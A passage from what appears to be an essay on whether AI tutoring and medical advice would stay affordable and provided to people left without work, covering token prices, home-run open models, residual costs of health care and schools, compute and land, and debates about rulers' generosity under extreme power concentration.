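Cheaper tokens don't always make a lesson or a consultation cheaper, because a service may use more of them. Some models write out long reasoning before they answer. The AI answers in Rwanda cost about a quarter more in Kinyarwanda than in English because the same content took more tokens. Daniel's talking tutor might use many more tokens than a typed one.

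The cheapness argument doesn't depend much on further price cuts for this part of the service. Halving $64 saves $32 a year, and few providers willing to pay $32 for a child's schooling would refuse to pay $64. A price rise would matter more. Today's prices may be below what the service costs companies to run, if investors are covering losses while the companies compete for users. Open-weight models offer some protection, since any firm with suitable hardware can run them and undercut a rival that charges too much. Prices could still rise for everybody if chips became scarce.

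### Free products from companies

When AI tutoring and medical advice cost a few dollars a month, the state might not have to decide whether to provide them. A company could give them to Ruth and Daniel for its own reasons, and several already offer similar services.

Google introduced a tutoring mode called Guided Learning in its Gemini chatbot in August 2025. It leads students through a problem with questions instead of giving them the answer. On November 3, 2026, Google announced that it was adding the mode worldwide to Google Classroom, the software many schools use to organize assignments (Rojas, 2026, *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*). Google will later test the mode in Search at some American schools.

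Some evidence suggests that AI tutoring works for children, whom StudentBench did not include. Google DeepMind, Fab AI and Sierra Leone's education ministry ran an eight-week randomized trial with 1,763 junior secondary students at 12 schools. Students who used Guided Learning gained 0.258 standard deviations in mathematics over the control group, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most.

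This still depends partly on the state. The classroom version reaches only schools that have enabled Gemini. From early 2027, Google plans to turn its AI products off for all school-age students' accounts until an administrator turns them on, a change made after educators and policymakers asked for more control. In a public school, that administrator works for the government. Google has some leverage over the decision, because a school that blocks the AI tools will also lose Google Search on its students' accounts. But if nobody at Daniel's school acts, the default will leave him without a tutor.

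Medical advice is easier to get, since an adult can ask a chatbot. Microsoft has Copilot Health for this purpose. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* describes plans to improve it with a medical model that the company is building with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. Ruth could describe Daniel's nights to a chatbot this evening. She would probably learn that waking most nights means his asthma is badly controlled and that he should see a clinician about a daily preventive inhaler.

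Companies, like governments, may have less reason to provide these services to people whose labor is no longer needed. They offer free products partly because users will later buy something, see advertisements or get used to software that an employer will one day pay for. A child who learns on Google's products may ask for them at work, but that reason doesn't apply to a child who will never have a job. Advertisers would also pay little to reach a family with no money.

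Suppose a company earns 1% of whatever its users spend, through advertisements and sales commissions. To recover the $64 for Daniel's tutor, it needs his family to spend $6,400 a year. If the state pays Ruth $10,000 and she spends it all, the company earns $100 and can keep the tutor free. If the state pays her $3,000, the company earns $30 and loses money on him. In this example, companies keep tutoring free only as long as the state gives people a reasonable income, so a government that no longer cared about Ruth could end it by cutting her payments, without changing its education policy.

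Companies might also continue because conversations with users help them improve their models, because free services are good publicity, or because some founders are generous. Since the service is so cheap, any one of these reasons might be enough. This is the same argument from low cost, applied to companies instead of governments. But serving ten million children at $64 each would cost $640 million a year, which a company under pressure to raise profits would notice.

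A company would probably make the free version worse before withdrawing it. It can save money while keeping the product free by switching users to a weaker model, limiting how many questions they ask or inserting more advertising. The weakest models are not always good enough. In StudentBench, students disputed the answers to about 11% of the mathematics practice problems from GPT-5.4 mini. The students weren't always right, but a seven-year-old would be unable to challenge a wrong answer.

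### Running a model at home

People can use open-weight models without depending on a company or a government. Once Ruth has the files, she can run the model offline, and nobody can withdraw it, change it or read what she types. *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases* compares a panel discussion among expert doctors, which costs about $140, with open models that could have no direct cost. This holds only for someone who already owns the computer needed to run them.

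What hardware she needs depends mainly on the size of the model. A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and the computer has to hold them in fast memory:

memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

Gemma 4 31B has about 31 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 62 gigabytes, which is more than a home computer's graphics card can hold. But people often round the parameters to 4 bits, which shrinks the model to about 16 gigabytes, plus a few more for the conversation, usually with some loss of quality. That fits on an expensive gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory or in a well-equipped laptop with 32. Northcutt and colleagues used Gemma through an online service, so their results may not hold for a compressed copy on a laptop.

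Suppose a suitable computer costs $2,000 and lasts five years, which works out to $400 a year. If it draws 400 watts during Daniel's 950 hours of lessons, it uses 380 kilowatt-hours, which cost $57 at 15 cents each. The total is $457 a year, about seven times what the online service costs. A data center is cheaper because its chips serve many people at once, while a home computer sits idle overnight and whenever Daniel stops to think.

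Ruth has no wage and may not have $2,000. If five families shared one machine for a total of 13 hours a day, each would pay $80 for hardware and $57 for electricity. A library, a church or a small charity could also run one for a neighborhood. Someone would still have to set it up and repair it, so this isn't quite provision by default, but it takes only modest organizing and doesn't depend on a ministry's permission or a billionaire's help.

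Medical advice from open models is also fairly good. In Rwanda, the open-weight models DeepSeek R1 and Meditron-70B averaged 4.16 and 3.99 out of 5 on English questions. Google's Gemini-2 averaged 4.56, and all three scored higher than the local clinicians. But Meditron's answers in Kinyarwanda were unusable, so families who speak a less common language might have fewer models to choose from. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters and would need over 330 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits per parameter, so it would have to run on a server that costs far more than a laptop.

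These models can keep working after companies stop supplying them. Google could stop publishing Gemma models tomorrow, and a government could forbid companies to host them, but millions of copies might already be on private computers. A copy from 2026 will still be able to teach reading and fractions in 2046, since neither will have changed. Its medical knowledge will become outdated sooner, because it won't include new drugs, new infections or revised guidelines. So even if every company and government lost interest in idle citizens, people with a working computer and electricity would probably keep a decent tutor and a medical adviser that slowly got worse. A hostile government could still confiscate computers or cut off the power, but that would take deliberate action rather than indifference.

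### What a free AI doctor may not do

In most places, Ruth can legally ask an AI anything about asthma and have it teach Daniel to read at home. Schooling raises legal questions mainly when a child has to attend a recognized school or needs an official certificate, and certificates matter less when employers aren't hiring.

Unlike medical advice, treatment can require a licensed person. A pharmacy in the United States won't dispense a steroid inhaler without a prescription, and the law generally allows only licensed people to write one.

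Regulators have begun to make small exceptions. In 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a system called UpDoc that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. According to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion article by the physician Rajiva Gupta, clinicians set the targets and the permitted range, and the system can withhold advice or send the patient to get help. It adjusts the dose of a drug that a person has already chosen. Utah announced a bolder experiment in January 2026, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews some existing prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Even a system like that would help Daniel only after a clinician had first prescribed his inhaler.

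Gupta wants regulators to continue this way, automating low-risk paperwork first and clinical tasks only after testing on local patients. He also warns India against giving AI-only care to people who can't afford a doctor. His caution is understandable, given how many of the Kenyan clinics' AI responses were potentially harmful. But if Ruth can't get a doctor at all, a rule that requires a human signature could leave Daniel without care from either a doctor or an AI.

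A doctor's signature also raises the price. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial with 2,069 patients, tested a chatbot that took patients' histories and suggested diagnoses before they saw a specialist. The chatbot shortened consultations by 28.7%, from 4.41 minutes to 3.14. At $150 an hour, 3.14 minutes of a doctor's time costs $7.85, about fifty times the 15 cents for an AI diagnosis. With a doctor involved in every consultation, Daniel's fifty consultations a year would cost almost $400 instead of $7.50.

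A government could remove most of that expense by letting AI systems prescribe a list of safe, common drugs. Changing the rule would cost it very little, but it would have to overrule doctors who objected and accept the blame when a child got the wrong drug. Companies, donors and neighbors with a shared computer can't change the rule themselves.

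## The costs that remain: drugs, buildings, equipment, compute and land

Even if an AI system could sign Daniel's prescription, somebody would still have to make the inhaler. The *residual cost* of a service is what it still costs after AI has made its advice, instruction and paperwork nearly free. If a service costs C today, AI can replace a share s of that cost, and the replacement costs a fraction r of what it replaces, the new cost is

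C′ = C × [(1 − s) + s·r].

Suppose good care costs $20,000 a year, AI can replace 40% of it, and r is close to zero. Care would then cost about $12,000. Even cheaper AI would barely lower that, because almost all of it pays for things that AI advice doesn't replace. For lessons and consultations, r is already a few percent or less, so the cost now depends mainly on s.

### What health spending pays for

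The United States spent $5.3 trillion on health in 2024, or $15,474 per person, according to the *NHE Fact Sheet* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). CMS runs the country's main public health insurance programs and keeps the official accounts of health spending. Its *National Health Expenditures 2024 Highlights* divides most of the total by type of service, and CMS gives separate shares for administration, public health and investment.

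These accounts show who received the money, but not how much of it paid for judgment and how much for the physical work of lifting patients, performing surgery and making the products they use. The third column below is therefore guesswork, and a doctor or an economist could reasonably change any number in it.

| Type of spending | Share of total | Part that AI might replace | Contribution to s |
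|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 31% | 20% | 6.2% |
| Doctors and clinics | 21% | 60% | 12.6% |
| Nursing homes, home care and other personal care | 13% | 10% | 1.3% |
| Retail prescription drugs | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Dentists, physical therapists and similar | 8% | 25% | 2.0% |
| Insurance and government administration | 7% | 80% | 5.6% |
| Research, buildings and equipment | 5% | 20% | 1.0% |
| Other medical products | 4% | 0% | 0% |
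| Public health | 3% | 50% | 1.5% |

The total for s is about 30%, which leaves about $10,800 of the $15,474. The entries for hospitals and for doctors and clinics matter most and are the hardest to guess. A doctor's office mostly provides judgment, but it also gives injections, does minor surgery and pays rent. Hospitals employ many people whose work is mainly thinking, but they also need nurses, surgeons and cleaners, and they buy scanners, implants and the drugs they use on their wards. If AI could replace 40% of hospital spending and 80% of spending on doctors and clinics, s would rise to about 40%, and roughly $9,300 would remain. To bring the cost down to $200, AI would have to replace almost 99% of all the spending.

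The United States spends far more per person on health care than other rich countries do. Ruth's government might therefore start from a much lower total, but it would still need hospitals and drugs.

Health care costs also differ widely by age. In 2020, personal health care cost $4,217 per child, $9,154 per working-age adult and $22,356 per person aged 65 or over. If AI saved 30% at every age, care would still cost about $3,000 per child and $15,600 per older person. A government that cared only slightly about its citizens might pay for younger people's care but not for older people's.

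### Drugs and their patents

Americans spent $467 billion on retail prescription drugs in 2024, or about $1,370 per person. The price of a drug often depends little on the cost of making it, because a patent lets one company keep rivals out for some years and charge far more than that cost.

Suppose a month's supply of a pill costs $5 to make and the company that holds the patent charges $500. A government that respects the patent has to pay $500 or negotiate a discount. Once the patent expires and other firms can make the pill, the price may fall much closer to $5. The $495 difference goes to the company, partly as a reward for developing the drug, and doesn't pay for scarce ingredients. A government could reduce it by shortening or overriding patents, but companies might then develop fewer drugs.

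For many drugs, the remaining cost is partly a political choice. If AI does much of the research, a smaller reward might be enough to keep companies developing new drugs, although they would still have to run patient trials, some of which take years. A ruler who controls both the courts and the drug companies could give everyone the $5 pill immediately, but a weaker government, or one that depends on the companies for its income, might find that politically difficult.

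The drugs in most demand are often new ones. CMS reports that demand for diabetes and weight-loss drugs kept rising in 2024 even as total drug spending grew more slowly. The agency expects high-cost retail drugs to keep raising health spending in 2026, according to the American Hospital Association. Daniel's case is easier because steroids for asthma are old drugs. But a patent can cover the inhaler as well as the medicine, so an old drug can still sell at a patented product's price.

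### What a school provides besides lessons

Moore and Nelson (2026), in *Revenues and Expenditures for Public Elementary and Secondary Education*, put the running costs of US public schools at $17,644 per pupil in 2023–24. Pay and benefits made up 76.8% of that, but even a perfect AI tutor for every pupil would not replace all the work this pays for. A teacher with 25 seven-year-olds also stops fights, ties shoelaces and notices when a child is ill, and someone would still have to do that.

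| Spending per pupil | Amount | Part that AI might replace | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | $10,329 | 50% | $5,165 |
| Support for pupils and teachers | $2,134 | 50% | $1,067 |
| Administration and other support | $2,072 | 60% | $829 |
| Running and maintaining buildings | $1,689 | 0% | $1,689 |
| Transport | $728 | 0% | $728 |
| Meals | $663 | 0% | $663 |

The percentages are again guesses. The 50% for instruction assumes the school replaces each teacher with an adult who costs half as much and mainly keeps order. With these numbers, s is about 42%, and about $10,200 of the running costs remains. If r is 1%, the AI adds another $74. Construction, property and equipment add about $2,200 per pupil, so the full residual cost is around $12,400 a year.

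Knowledge was already a cheap part of schooling before AI. Textbooks accounted for $74 of the $18,905 spent per pupil in 2022–23, according to the National Center for Education Statistics. Computers and the internet made information cheaper, yet running costs per pupil rose by about half between 1990–91 and 2022–23, after adjusting for inflation. An AI tutor can replace more of a teacher's work than a textbook can, because it answers questions and adapts to the child. But it saves a school money only if the school employs fewer adults or pays them less.

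School meals are a small expense that AI does little to reduce. In 2022–23, schools spent $608 per pupil on food services, including $269 on supplies, largely food, and $254 on pay and benefits. A robot kitchen might eventually save the pay and benefits, but schools would still have to buy the food.

The formula misses how mass idleness would change one of these costs. Schools look after children while their parents work, but Ruth has no job, so she doesn't need that care. Her government could close Daniel's school, give him an AI tutor at home and save nearly all of the $17,644, while still truthfully saying that every child has a private tutor.

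This would shift some of the costs to Ruth. She would have to supervise Daniel, heat the apartment and give him lunch out of whatever the state pays her. He would also lose contact with other children and with adults who might notice that he had stopped turning up or was struggling to breathe. American schools spend $1,215 per pupil on attendance staff, social workers, nurses, counselors and similar support, and a provider that counts only instruction as schooling can record all of that as a saving.

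### How free advice leads to more treatment

The formula also assumes that people use as much care as before. Free advice could lead them to use more, since some people who ask about a symptom will turn out to need treatment.

Dhruv Khullar, a physician and health policy researcher, made a version of this argument in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in August 2026. As Weill Cornell Medicine's *How Will AI Impact the Future of the Clinical Workforce?* recounts, Khullar compares medical AI to cataract surgery and joint replacement. Once these operations became quicker, safer and less work for surgeons, many more patients had them. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which people who can use a resource more efficiently may use more of it in total. Khullar thinks AI could likewise increase the amount of care, and even the number of people who work in it.

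Suppose that 100 people in a town see a doctor about a symptom, at $150 each, and ten of them need a treatment that costs $2,000. The town spends $35,000. If an AI system then gives the same advice free, and 300 people ask, of whom 25 need the treatment, the town spends $50,000 on treatment alone, 43% more than its previous total. Fifteen more people get treatment they needed, which is good for the town but less welcome to a provider that agreed to free medicine because it expected to pay almost nothing.

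Something like this already happens. Haider Warraich, a cardiologist who also manages research programs for the US government, told a conference in November 2026 about two patients whom ChatGPT had prompted to seek care. One had suddenly had trouble speaking and writing while shopping, and doctors found that the other had had a heart attack. Health Data Management's *Doctors disagree on whether AI's time savings will reach patients* (2026) reports the discussion, in which Warraich also asked what incentive a health system has to give patients the time that AI saves. Another panelist, Carolyn Jasik, expected some patients to pay extra for more time with a doctor, which Ruth couldn't afford.

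Total spending figures fit Khullar's argument but don't test it, because many things besides AI affect how much care people use. US health spending grew by 7.2% in 2024, and CMS attributes most of the growth to people using more care and different kinds of care. Prices rose more slowly, by 3.4% for hospitals and 1.8% for doctors and clinics.

The payment system also adds to costs. Kocher, Zhao and Duffy, in *Thinking About the Impact of AI on U.S. Health Care Costs*, expect AI to raise American spending in the short to medium term while improving access and quality. They give two main reasons: insurers mostly pay for each service separately, which rewards doing more, and a few large companies dominate many hospital and insurance markets. Ruth's government could avoid the first problem by giving clinics a fixed budget, but that would give them an incentive to find less illness.

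Cheap advice can also prevent expensive treatment. If Daniel gets a preventive inhaler this month, he may avoid a night in the emergency department next winter. The balance of added costs and savings probably differs by disease, but a provider that gives everyone honest diagnoses will probably see its other medical costs change. A provider that cares very little about patients might make the AI slower to recommend scans, or keep the recommendations and let the queue for scanners grow. In a 2026 Kenyan trial that Gupta cites in the Hindustan Times, AI improved diagnoses without significantly reducing treatment failures.

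### If robots can nurse and build

The main weakness of the calculations so far is that they assume physical costs stay at today's level. If nobody needs Ruth's labor, machines can presumably also wash patients, cook school lunches, assemble scanners and build clinics. The $10,800 of residual health costs is mostly the wages of people who do such work or make the goods it requires. Without those wages, most of the residual cost might disappear.

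In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what such an economy would look like. He assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of valuable work if it has enough computing power, or *compute*. This includes physical work, where computers control machines, and care that seems to need a human touch. He asks whether parents would really refuse an AI system that could diagnose and treat their sick child well just because it wasn't human.

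In the model, the amount of a given kind of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α,

where L is the labor that people put into it, Q is the compute that machines put into it, and α is the compute needed to do what one person does in a given time. If a unit of compute could produce goods worth A elsewhere, machine work that replaces an hour of nursing costs A × α. Suppose it takes 50 units of compute and each unit could otherwise produce 10 cents' worth of goods. The hour then costs $5, even though no one receives a wage.

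Output in this model eventually grows in step with total compute, while A settles at a constant level. An hour of robot nursing would therefore still cost $5 when the economy was a hundred times larger. That cost would approach zero as a share of what a government or a billionaire could afford. The argument that advice will be cheap therefore extends to almost all of medicine and schooling, and this is the best reason to think that today's remaining costs are a poor guide to the distant future.

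Much of this depends on the assumption about physical work. *Moravec's paradox* is the observation that walking, grasping and seeing are often harder for machines than tasks that people find intellectually difficult. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds essential physical tasks to Restrepo's model and examines when people would still do them. If total compute has a ceiling, human work can persist as long as automation is expensive enough. If compute grows without limit, human work persists only if there is at least one essential physical task that machines can never do, at any price.

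As of late 2026, no robot can do most of a nurse's job at a reasonable price. Washing a frightened old woman without hurting her is much harder than moving identical boxes, and a mistake does more harm. The available spending data are two years old and show no sign that machines were making this kind of care cheaper. In 2024, spending rose 7.3% on nursing homes and 10.2% on home health care.

Yet the reply doesn't depend entirely on robots. If machines can't nurse, the economy still needs human nurses, so some people still have work and the state has a reason to train them. And if millions of people have no other paid work available, hiring them costs little. Ruth and her neighbors could supervise a classroom, or look after each other's parents while an AI system told them how to change a dressing or when to call for help. In Restrepo's model, the most anyone would pay them is the value of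 the compute they save, $5 an hour in the example. They might well accept that, or do the work for nothing.

This wouldn't give Daniel's grandmother a new hip, because an untrained neighbor can't perform surgery even with very good instructions. It could still remove much of the cost of minding children and caring for frail people. Both are large parts of the remaining cost, and both need patience more than long training. The neighbors would need some organizing, and somebody would have to let them use clinics and schools.

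The years before robots become capable could be the hardest. Suppose AI has taken over office work like Ruth's but not surgery or nursing. The economy grows quickly, and rich people want more care, which only people can provide. Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel write in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that if labor remains essential for some important services, demand for that labor soars, and workers' share of income could even increase. Khullar makes a similar point about medicine, where one failed step can ruin the result of all the others, so the human steps become more valuable when AI does the other steps well. A surgeon's wages might then rise while Ruth has none, and the price of an operation would rise too.

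### Compute, energy and land

Resources such as compute would still have opportunity costs in an economy without workers. If other uses of chips became so profitable that compute cost a hundred times as much, an hour's lesson from Gemma would cost $6.70 instead of $0.067. Daniel's school year would cost about $6,400, more than twice the cost of his share of a human teacher.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, think compute could earn very high returns at first. Once companies have built enough of it, compute may earn no more than ordinary capital such as a factory, but they warn that the adjustment could take a long time. Restrepo finds that if a shortage of compute limits automation, the value of each unit falls steadily as more becomes available. If the limit is a lack of good algorithms, that value can jump each time a breakthrough gives chips profitable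 new work to do.

Such jumps would affect tutoring fairly little because it needs so little compute. A model with 31 billion parameters does roughly 62 billion operations to produce each token, so a lesson at 50 tokens a second takes about 3 trillion operations a second. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers have a peak capacity of about 10²¹ operations a second, enough in principle for 300 million such lessons at once. Real chips run well below their peak, and most are already in use for other things. But giving everyone in a country of 50 million people an hour's lesson a day would take less than 1% of that peak capacity, and the world has added many chips since 2023.

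Robots that nurse and build would use much more compute, along with energy and metals. Factories can keep making chips, but the supply of land can hardly grow. When AI lets the economy expand its labor almost without limit, production is limited by the inputs that remain scarce, and their owners can charge more and more for them. An AI company that wants land for a power plant could then outbid a school, even if the school's teachers and builders cost nothing.

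Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI, because a small group of them could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Idle citizens could run their own schools and clinics there in the same way. But Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production also needs other finite resources, since people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of usable land and energy.

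How serious this is depends on how much of the world's income goes to the owners of natural resources. Call that share ν, and suppose that schools and clinics use a fraction φ of all natural resources, measured by value. Their resource cost, as a share of the whole economy, is

φ × ν.

This product does not depend on the size of the economy. If the economy grows a hundredfold and ν stays the same, rents on the same land also grow a hundredfold, so the site of Daniel's school becomes no more affordable. Land is therefore an exception to the cheapness argument.

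The exception is small today. Trammell puts ν at about 5% and sees few signs that it is rising. If φ is, for illustration, 0.5%, the resources for every school and clinic cost 0.025% of output, which a provider willing to spend 0.1% can easily afford. Trammell expects ν to approach 100% eventually, if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. If ν reached 50%, those resources would cost 0.25% of output, more than the provider would be willing to spend.

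Trammell also thinks ν may stay low for a long time, and that rich people and their machines may not want the land where people like Ruth live. The price of the median American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Trammell suggests that future quadrillionaires might compete for the most beautiful beaches but won't want ordinary houses around Kansas City. A clinic on an ordinary street there could stay cheap for decades.

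A shortage of land would affect food and housing earlier and more severely than classrooms, since growing food takes far more land than teaching does. A country could protect its people by giving each of them a permanent, unsellable right to some land and energy. That would take a special law, passed while citizens still had enough power to get it, so the land and energy wouldn't be provided by default.

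In the near future, a provider can offer lessons, answers to medical questions, reminders and most paperwork for almost nothing. Drugs whose patents have expired, simple tests and school lunches are cheap, but their cost adds up over a whole population. Operations, hospital stays, years of nursing, newly patented drugs and a staffed school building are expensive, and only some of these costs would fall if idle people did more of the work. Daniel mostly needs the first two kinds of help for his asthma, while his grandmother would need the third if she broke her hip.

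## Whether weak motives are enough when a good is cheap

If AI lessons and medical advice cost $72 a year and are worth $5,000 to Daniel, a provider moved only by kindness will pay for them as long as it gives his welfare at least 1.5% of the weight it gives its own. Skeptics of this argument mostly doubt that the powerful would still care even that much about him. They have debated this more online than in academic papers. One of the fuller exchanges is in the replies to *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of research notes on how AI might leave a few people with power over everyone else.

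### Beliefs that follow interests

One participant in that exchange thinks promises to share AI's wealth are mostly sincere but won't last, because people's ideas of right and wrong eventually follow their material interests. Even if a government started supporting everyone, its rulers would ask after a few years or decades why they were feeding people they didn't need. The participant gives the example of slavery. European Christians had taken little interest in Africa and had mostly opposed enslaving other Christians, but when their American colonies needed cheap labor, they found religious reasons for enslaving Africans. For idle citizens, the participant expects a quieter change, such as an allowance that buys less each year as the money goes to "worthier" enterprises.

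Slaveholders, however, made fortunes from a practice that their beliefs helped them justify. A ruler who decides that Daniel doesn't deserve a tutor saves $72 a year. If self-interest distorts beliefs, it presumably does so less when there is less to gain, so the tutor's low price should make a ruler less likely to start believing that Daniel doesn't deserve one.

I think the tutor's low cost protects it less than it seems to, because people rarely judge each service separately. Ruth's food and rent might cost the state $10,000 a year, which gives its ruler a real reason to start seeing idle people as parasites. A ruler who sees them that way may cancel the tutor too, without asking what it costs.

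In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Seth Herd argues that Russian nobles could have lowered their serfs' dues and labor with little loss of comfort, but mostly didn't. He concludes that they gave the serfs' welfare a low weight, but not zero, and that a ruler with superintelligent AI could be generous while giving up almost nothing. He says that everything he knows about the period comes from asking two AI models, so the example is more an illustration than evidence. A critic replied that this isn't reassuring, because someone who will do enormous harm for a small profit is what most people mean by a bad person. Herd answered that in his scenario there would be no profit left to make.

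They mostly agree about the nobles. Both think the weight was very small, and the question is whether the cost would be even smaller. It might be for a tutor, but not for land, as the last section showed. Herd himself notes that the United States wiped out Native Americans to take their land.

### The people who win power and what it does to them

Ajeya Cotra's *Does power corrupt?* distinguishes the idea that power makes people worse from the idea that worse people are more likely to get power, because they want it more and will give up more for it, including their decency. Cotra suspects that the second pattern is more reliable. Her example is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who she thinks was equally ruthless before, during and after his years as a billionaire. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* also warns that many of the ways power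 becomes concentrated select for the wrong people.

A reader of Cotra's essay pointed out that unkind people can be much more common among those who gain power than among those who seek it. Suppose 10% of the people who seek power are unkind, and they are five times as likely to succeed as the rest. Then 36% of those who gain power are unkind (0.5/(0.5 + 0.9)).

But the cheapness argument needs only a ruler who isn't completely indifferent or hostile, and selection for power would have to be severe to rule out such a ruler. In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, a debate between Herd and Vladimir Slepnev, Herd guesses that fewer than 1% of people wish most others harm, though he thinks such people are more common among the powerful. If they are 1% of the population and ten times as likely as others to win power, a single ruler has a 9% chance of being one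 of them. That is close to the top of Herd's 1% to 10% range for the chance of a truly horrible outcome. These numbers are guesses, and they are little help in estimating the chance of a ruler who wishes Ruth well in principle but never thinks about her.

Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, believes that power also changes people. In the replies to the research notes, he wrote that most people are "pretty corruptible by power", especially power over a group they see as different from themselves. His example in the debate is King Leopold II, who treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly during the same years. Slepnev attributes the difference to how much power Leopold had over each group, while Herd attributes it to the rubber Leopold wanted from the Congo. The example can't show which explanation is right, because Leopold had both more power and more to gain in the Congo.

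Herd, another participant in the replies, disagrees with Slepnev. He argues that power mostly leaves people's values alone but distorts their picture of the world, since everyone around a ruler has a reason to flatter. His example is the Soviet region of Ryazan, whose party chief assured Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals trying to do it that he crippled production for years. An honest AI adviser would have caught this. Slepnev doubts that rulers would want one, because they have always liked yes-men and could now have an AI that flatters them too. Herd replies that a ruler would have to order the AI to flatter him, and would remember having given the order.

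Bad information is a common danger in teaching and medicine. A minister might be pleased to read that every child has a tutor, without being told that one boy, Daniel, hasn't opened his since March. The AI system that runs the tutor would have a record of this and could report it at no extra cost. A ruler with even a mild wish for Daniel to learn would gain from hearing the truth, but one who mainly wants to feel generous might prefer not to ask.

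### Rivals who can't afford to be kind

Slepnev's other objection is that if several AI-assisted rulers compete, helping ordinary people puts a ruler at a disadvantage, whatever that ruler's character, so the winners will probably be those who care least. He thinks competition can use up any amount of wealth, and that a ruler who refuses to compete will lose. Herd expects such a contest to be fairly short, because rivals can't keep building weapons forever without using them. Like Alexander, he thinks even 1% of a much larger economy would be plenty for ordinary people.

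The size of this disadvantage depends on what the help costs, which neither of them works out. Suppose two rival states each have revenue of $10 trillion, reinvest all of it and grow by 30% a year. One of them also gives its 50 million citizens the $72 service. That takes $3.6 billion, or 0.036% of revenue, and lowers its growth rate from 30% to about 29.99%. After fifty years it is 0.4% smaller than its rival, a difference that would matter far less than luck. But if it also pays for everyone's food and rent, at 5% of revenue, its growth falls to 28.5% and after fifty years it is 44% smaller. Competition of this kind could therefore eliminate rulers who pay for food and rent while hardly affecting those who provide only the $72 service.

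Frightened rulers may not calculate this way. According to one of the replies, factions are likely to see each other as threats to their survival more often once AI has removed the fear of revolt. But enemies have made exceptions in the middle of a war when doing so required little of them. In 1985 the government and the guerrillas in El Salvador stopped fighting on three days so that health workers could vaccinate about 250,000 children. UNICEF and the Catholic Church had to persuade both sides, but neither had to give up much.

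### People who already have enough

There are also reasons to expect the very rich to be more generous than their record suggests. The commenter Sharmake, replying to *New 80k problem profile*, which introduces an article on extreme power concentration, argues that people soon run out of things to want for themselves. Someone who owns a galaxy gains almost nothing from a second one, so even a weak concern for others would begin to determine how they use the rest. Sharmake adds that the worst outcomes would take very little to prevent, and that most people would have no strong reason to let them happen. A participant in the other discussion similarly argues that people who already have nearly everything they want gain little from a coup. The participant cites Norway, which stayed a democracy after it found oil, but admits that this is a single case.

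The giving record of today's billionaires offers limited support. A commenter on *Aligned AI is dual use technology* cites a Forbes finding that the 400 richest Americans of 2023 had given away more than $250 billion, less than 6% of their combined net worth. If people wanted nothing more for themselves after a few hundred million dollars, that share should be much higher. Some of the 400 have promised to give more when they die, and much of their wealth is in companies they want to control. But 6% is plenty for cheap services, since a tenth of that $250 billion would pay for the $72 service for 50 million people for almost seven years.

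One reply is that a single willing provider may be enough. In the discussion of the research notes, someone imagined the kinder rulers setting up sanctuaries for ordinary people, and asked what the other rulers would gain by interfering. Slepnev asked in reply why all the poor would end up in the sanctuaries rather than under someone worse. This is a good objection to sanctuaries, which have a location and limited places, but it is weaker against an AI tutor, which can reach Daniel wherever he lives unless his ruler blocks it.

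Slepnev thinks history shows that people's natural goodness is fairly limited, and mentions the homelessness that rich countries could easily prevent. But housing costs thousands of dollars per person per year, so homelessness is weak evidence of what people do when help is nearly free. Some existing goods provide more direct evidence.

### Goods that already cost almost nothing

The prices and coverage below are approximate and come from UNICEF, the World Health Organization (WHO), UNAIDS and the US Department of Agriculture.

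| Good | Price | Who pays | Coverage | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oral rehydration salts and zinc | $0.50 per illness | Families, governments, donors | Under half of children with diarrhea | Health workers don't offer them |
| HIV pills | Under $45 per year | Patients' governments, the US, other donors | 77% of people with HIV in 2024 | Testing and follow-up, then aid cuts |
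| Summer food money for US children | $120 per child per summer | US federal government | 37 of 50 states in 2024 | Governors refused, or states weren't ready |
| Vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough | About $1 per dose | Governments and donors | 85% of infants had three doses in 2024 | War and weak health services |
| Iodized salt | About $0.05 per person per year | Salt companies and their customers | Nearly 90% of people | Small producers who don't add iodine |

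Oral rehydration salts are a mix of sugar and salts that a parent dissolves in clean water. They replace what a child loses through diarrhea and prevent most deaths from dehydration. Yet diarrheal disease still kills about 444,000 children under five a year, according to WHO's 2024 fact sheet, which also reports nearly 1.7 billion cases of childhood diarrhea annually. At 50 cents each, treating every case would cost $850 million, about 0.12% of Elon Musk's fortune. Hundreds of people and most governments could afford that, and donors have been paying for the salts for decades. A lack of money or willing donors therefore can't easily explain why about half of children with diarrhea don't get them.

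In an experiment published in *Science* in 2024, Zachary Wagner, Manoj Mohanan and colleagues tested why private health providers in India fail to prescribe oral rehydration salts for children with diarrhea. They sent actors posing as the father of a sick two-year-old to more than 2,000 providers in two states. Some actors said they would like the salts, while others asked for an antibiotic or expressed no preference. Some providers had received a free supply of the salts beforehand. Providers were 27 percentage points more likely to prescribe the salts when the actor asked for them, while the free supply raised the likelihood by only seven points. Wagner and colleagues calculated that 42% of the failure to prescribe came from providers' belief that parents didn't want the salts, 6% from lack of stock and 5% from the profit on other drugs.

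Most of these providers knew that the salts worked. Their mistake about what parents wanted went on for years, and nobody had the job of correcting it. A ruler who felt mildly kind toward these children would have noticed nothing wrong, because the salts were cheap, legal and sold in nearly every town.

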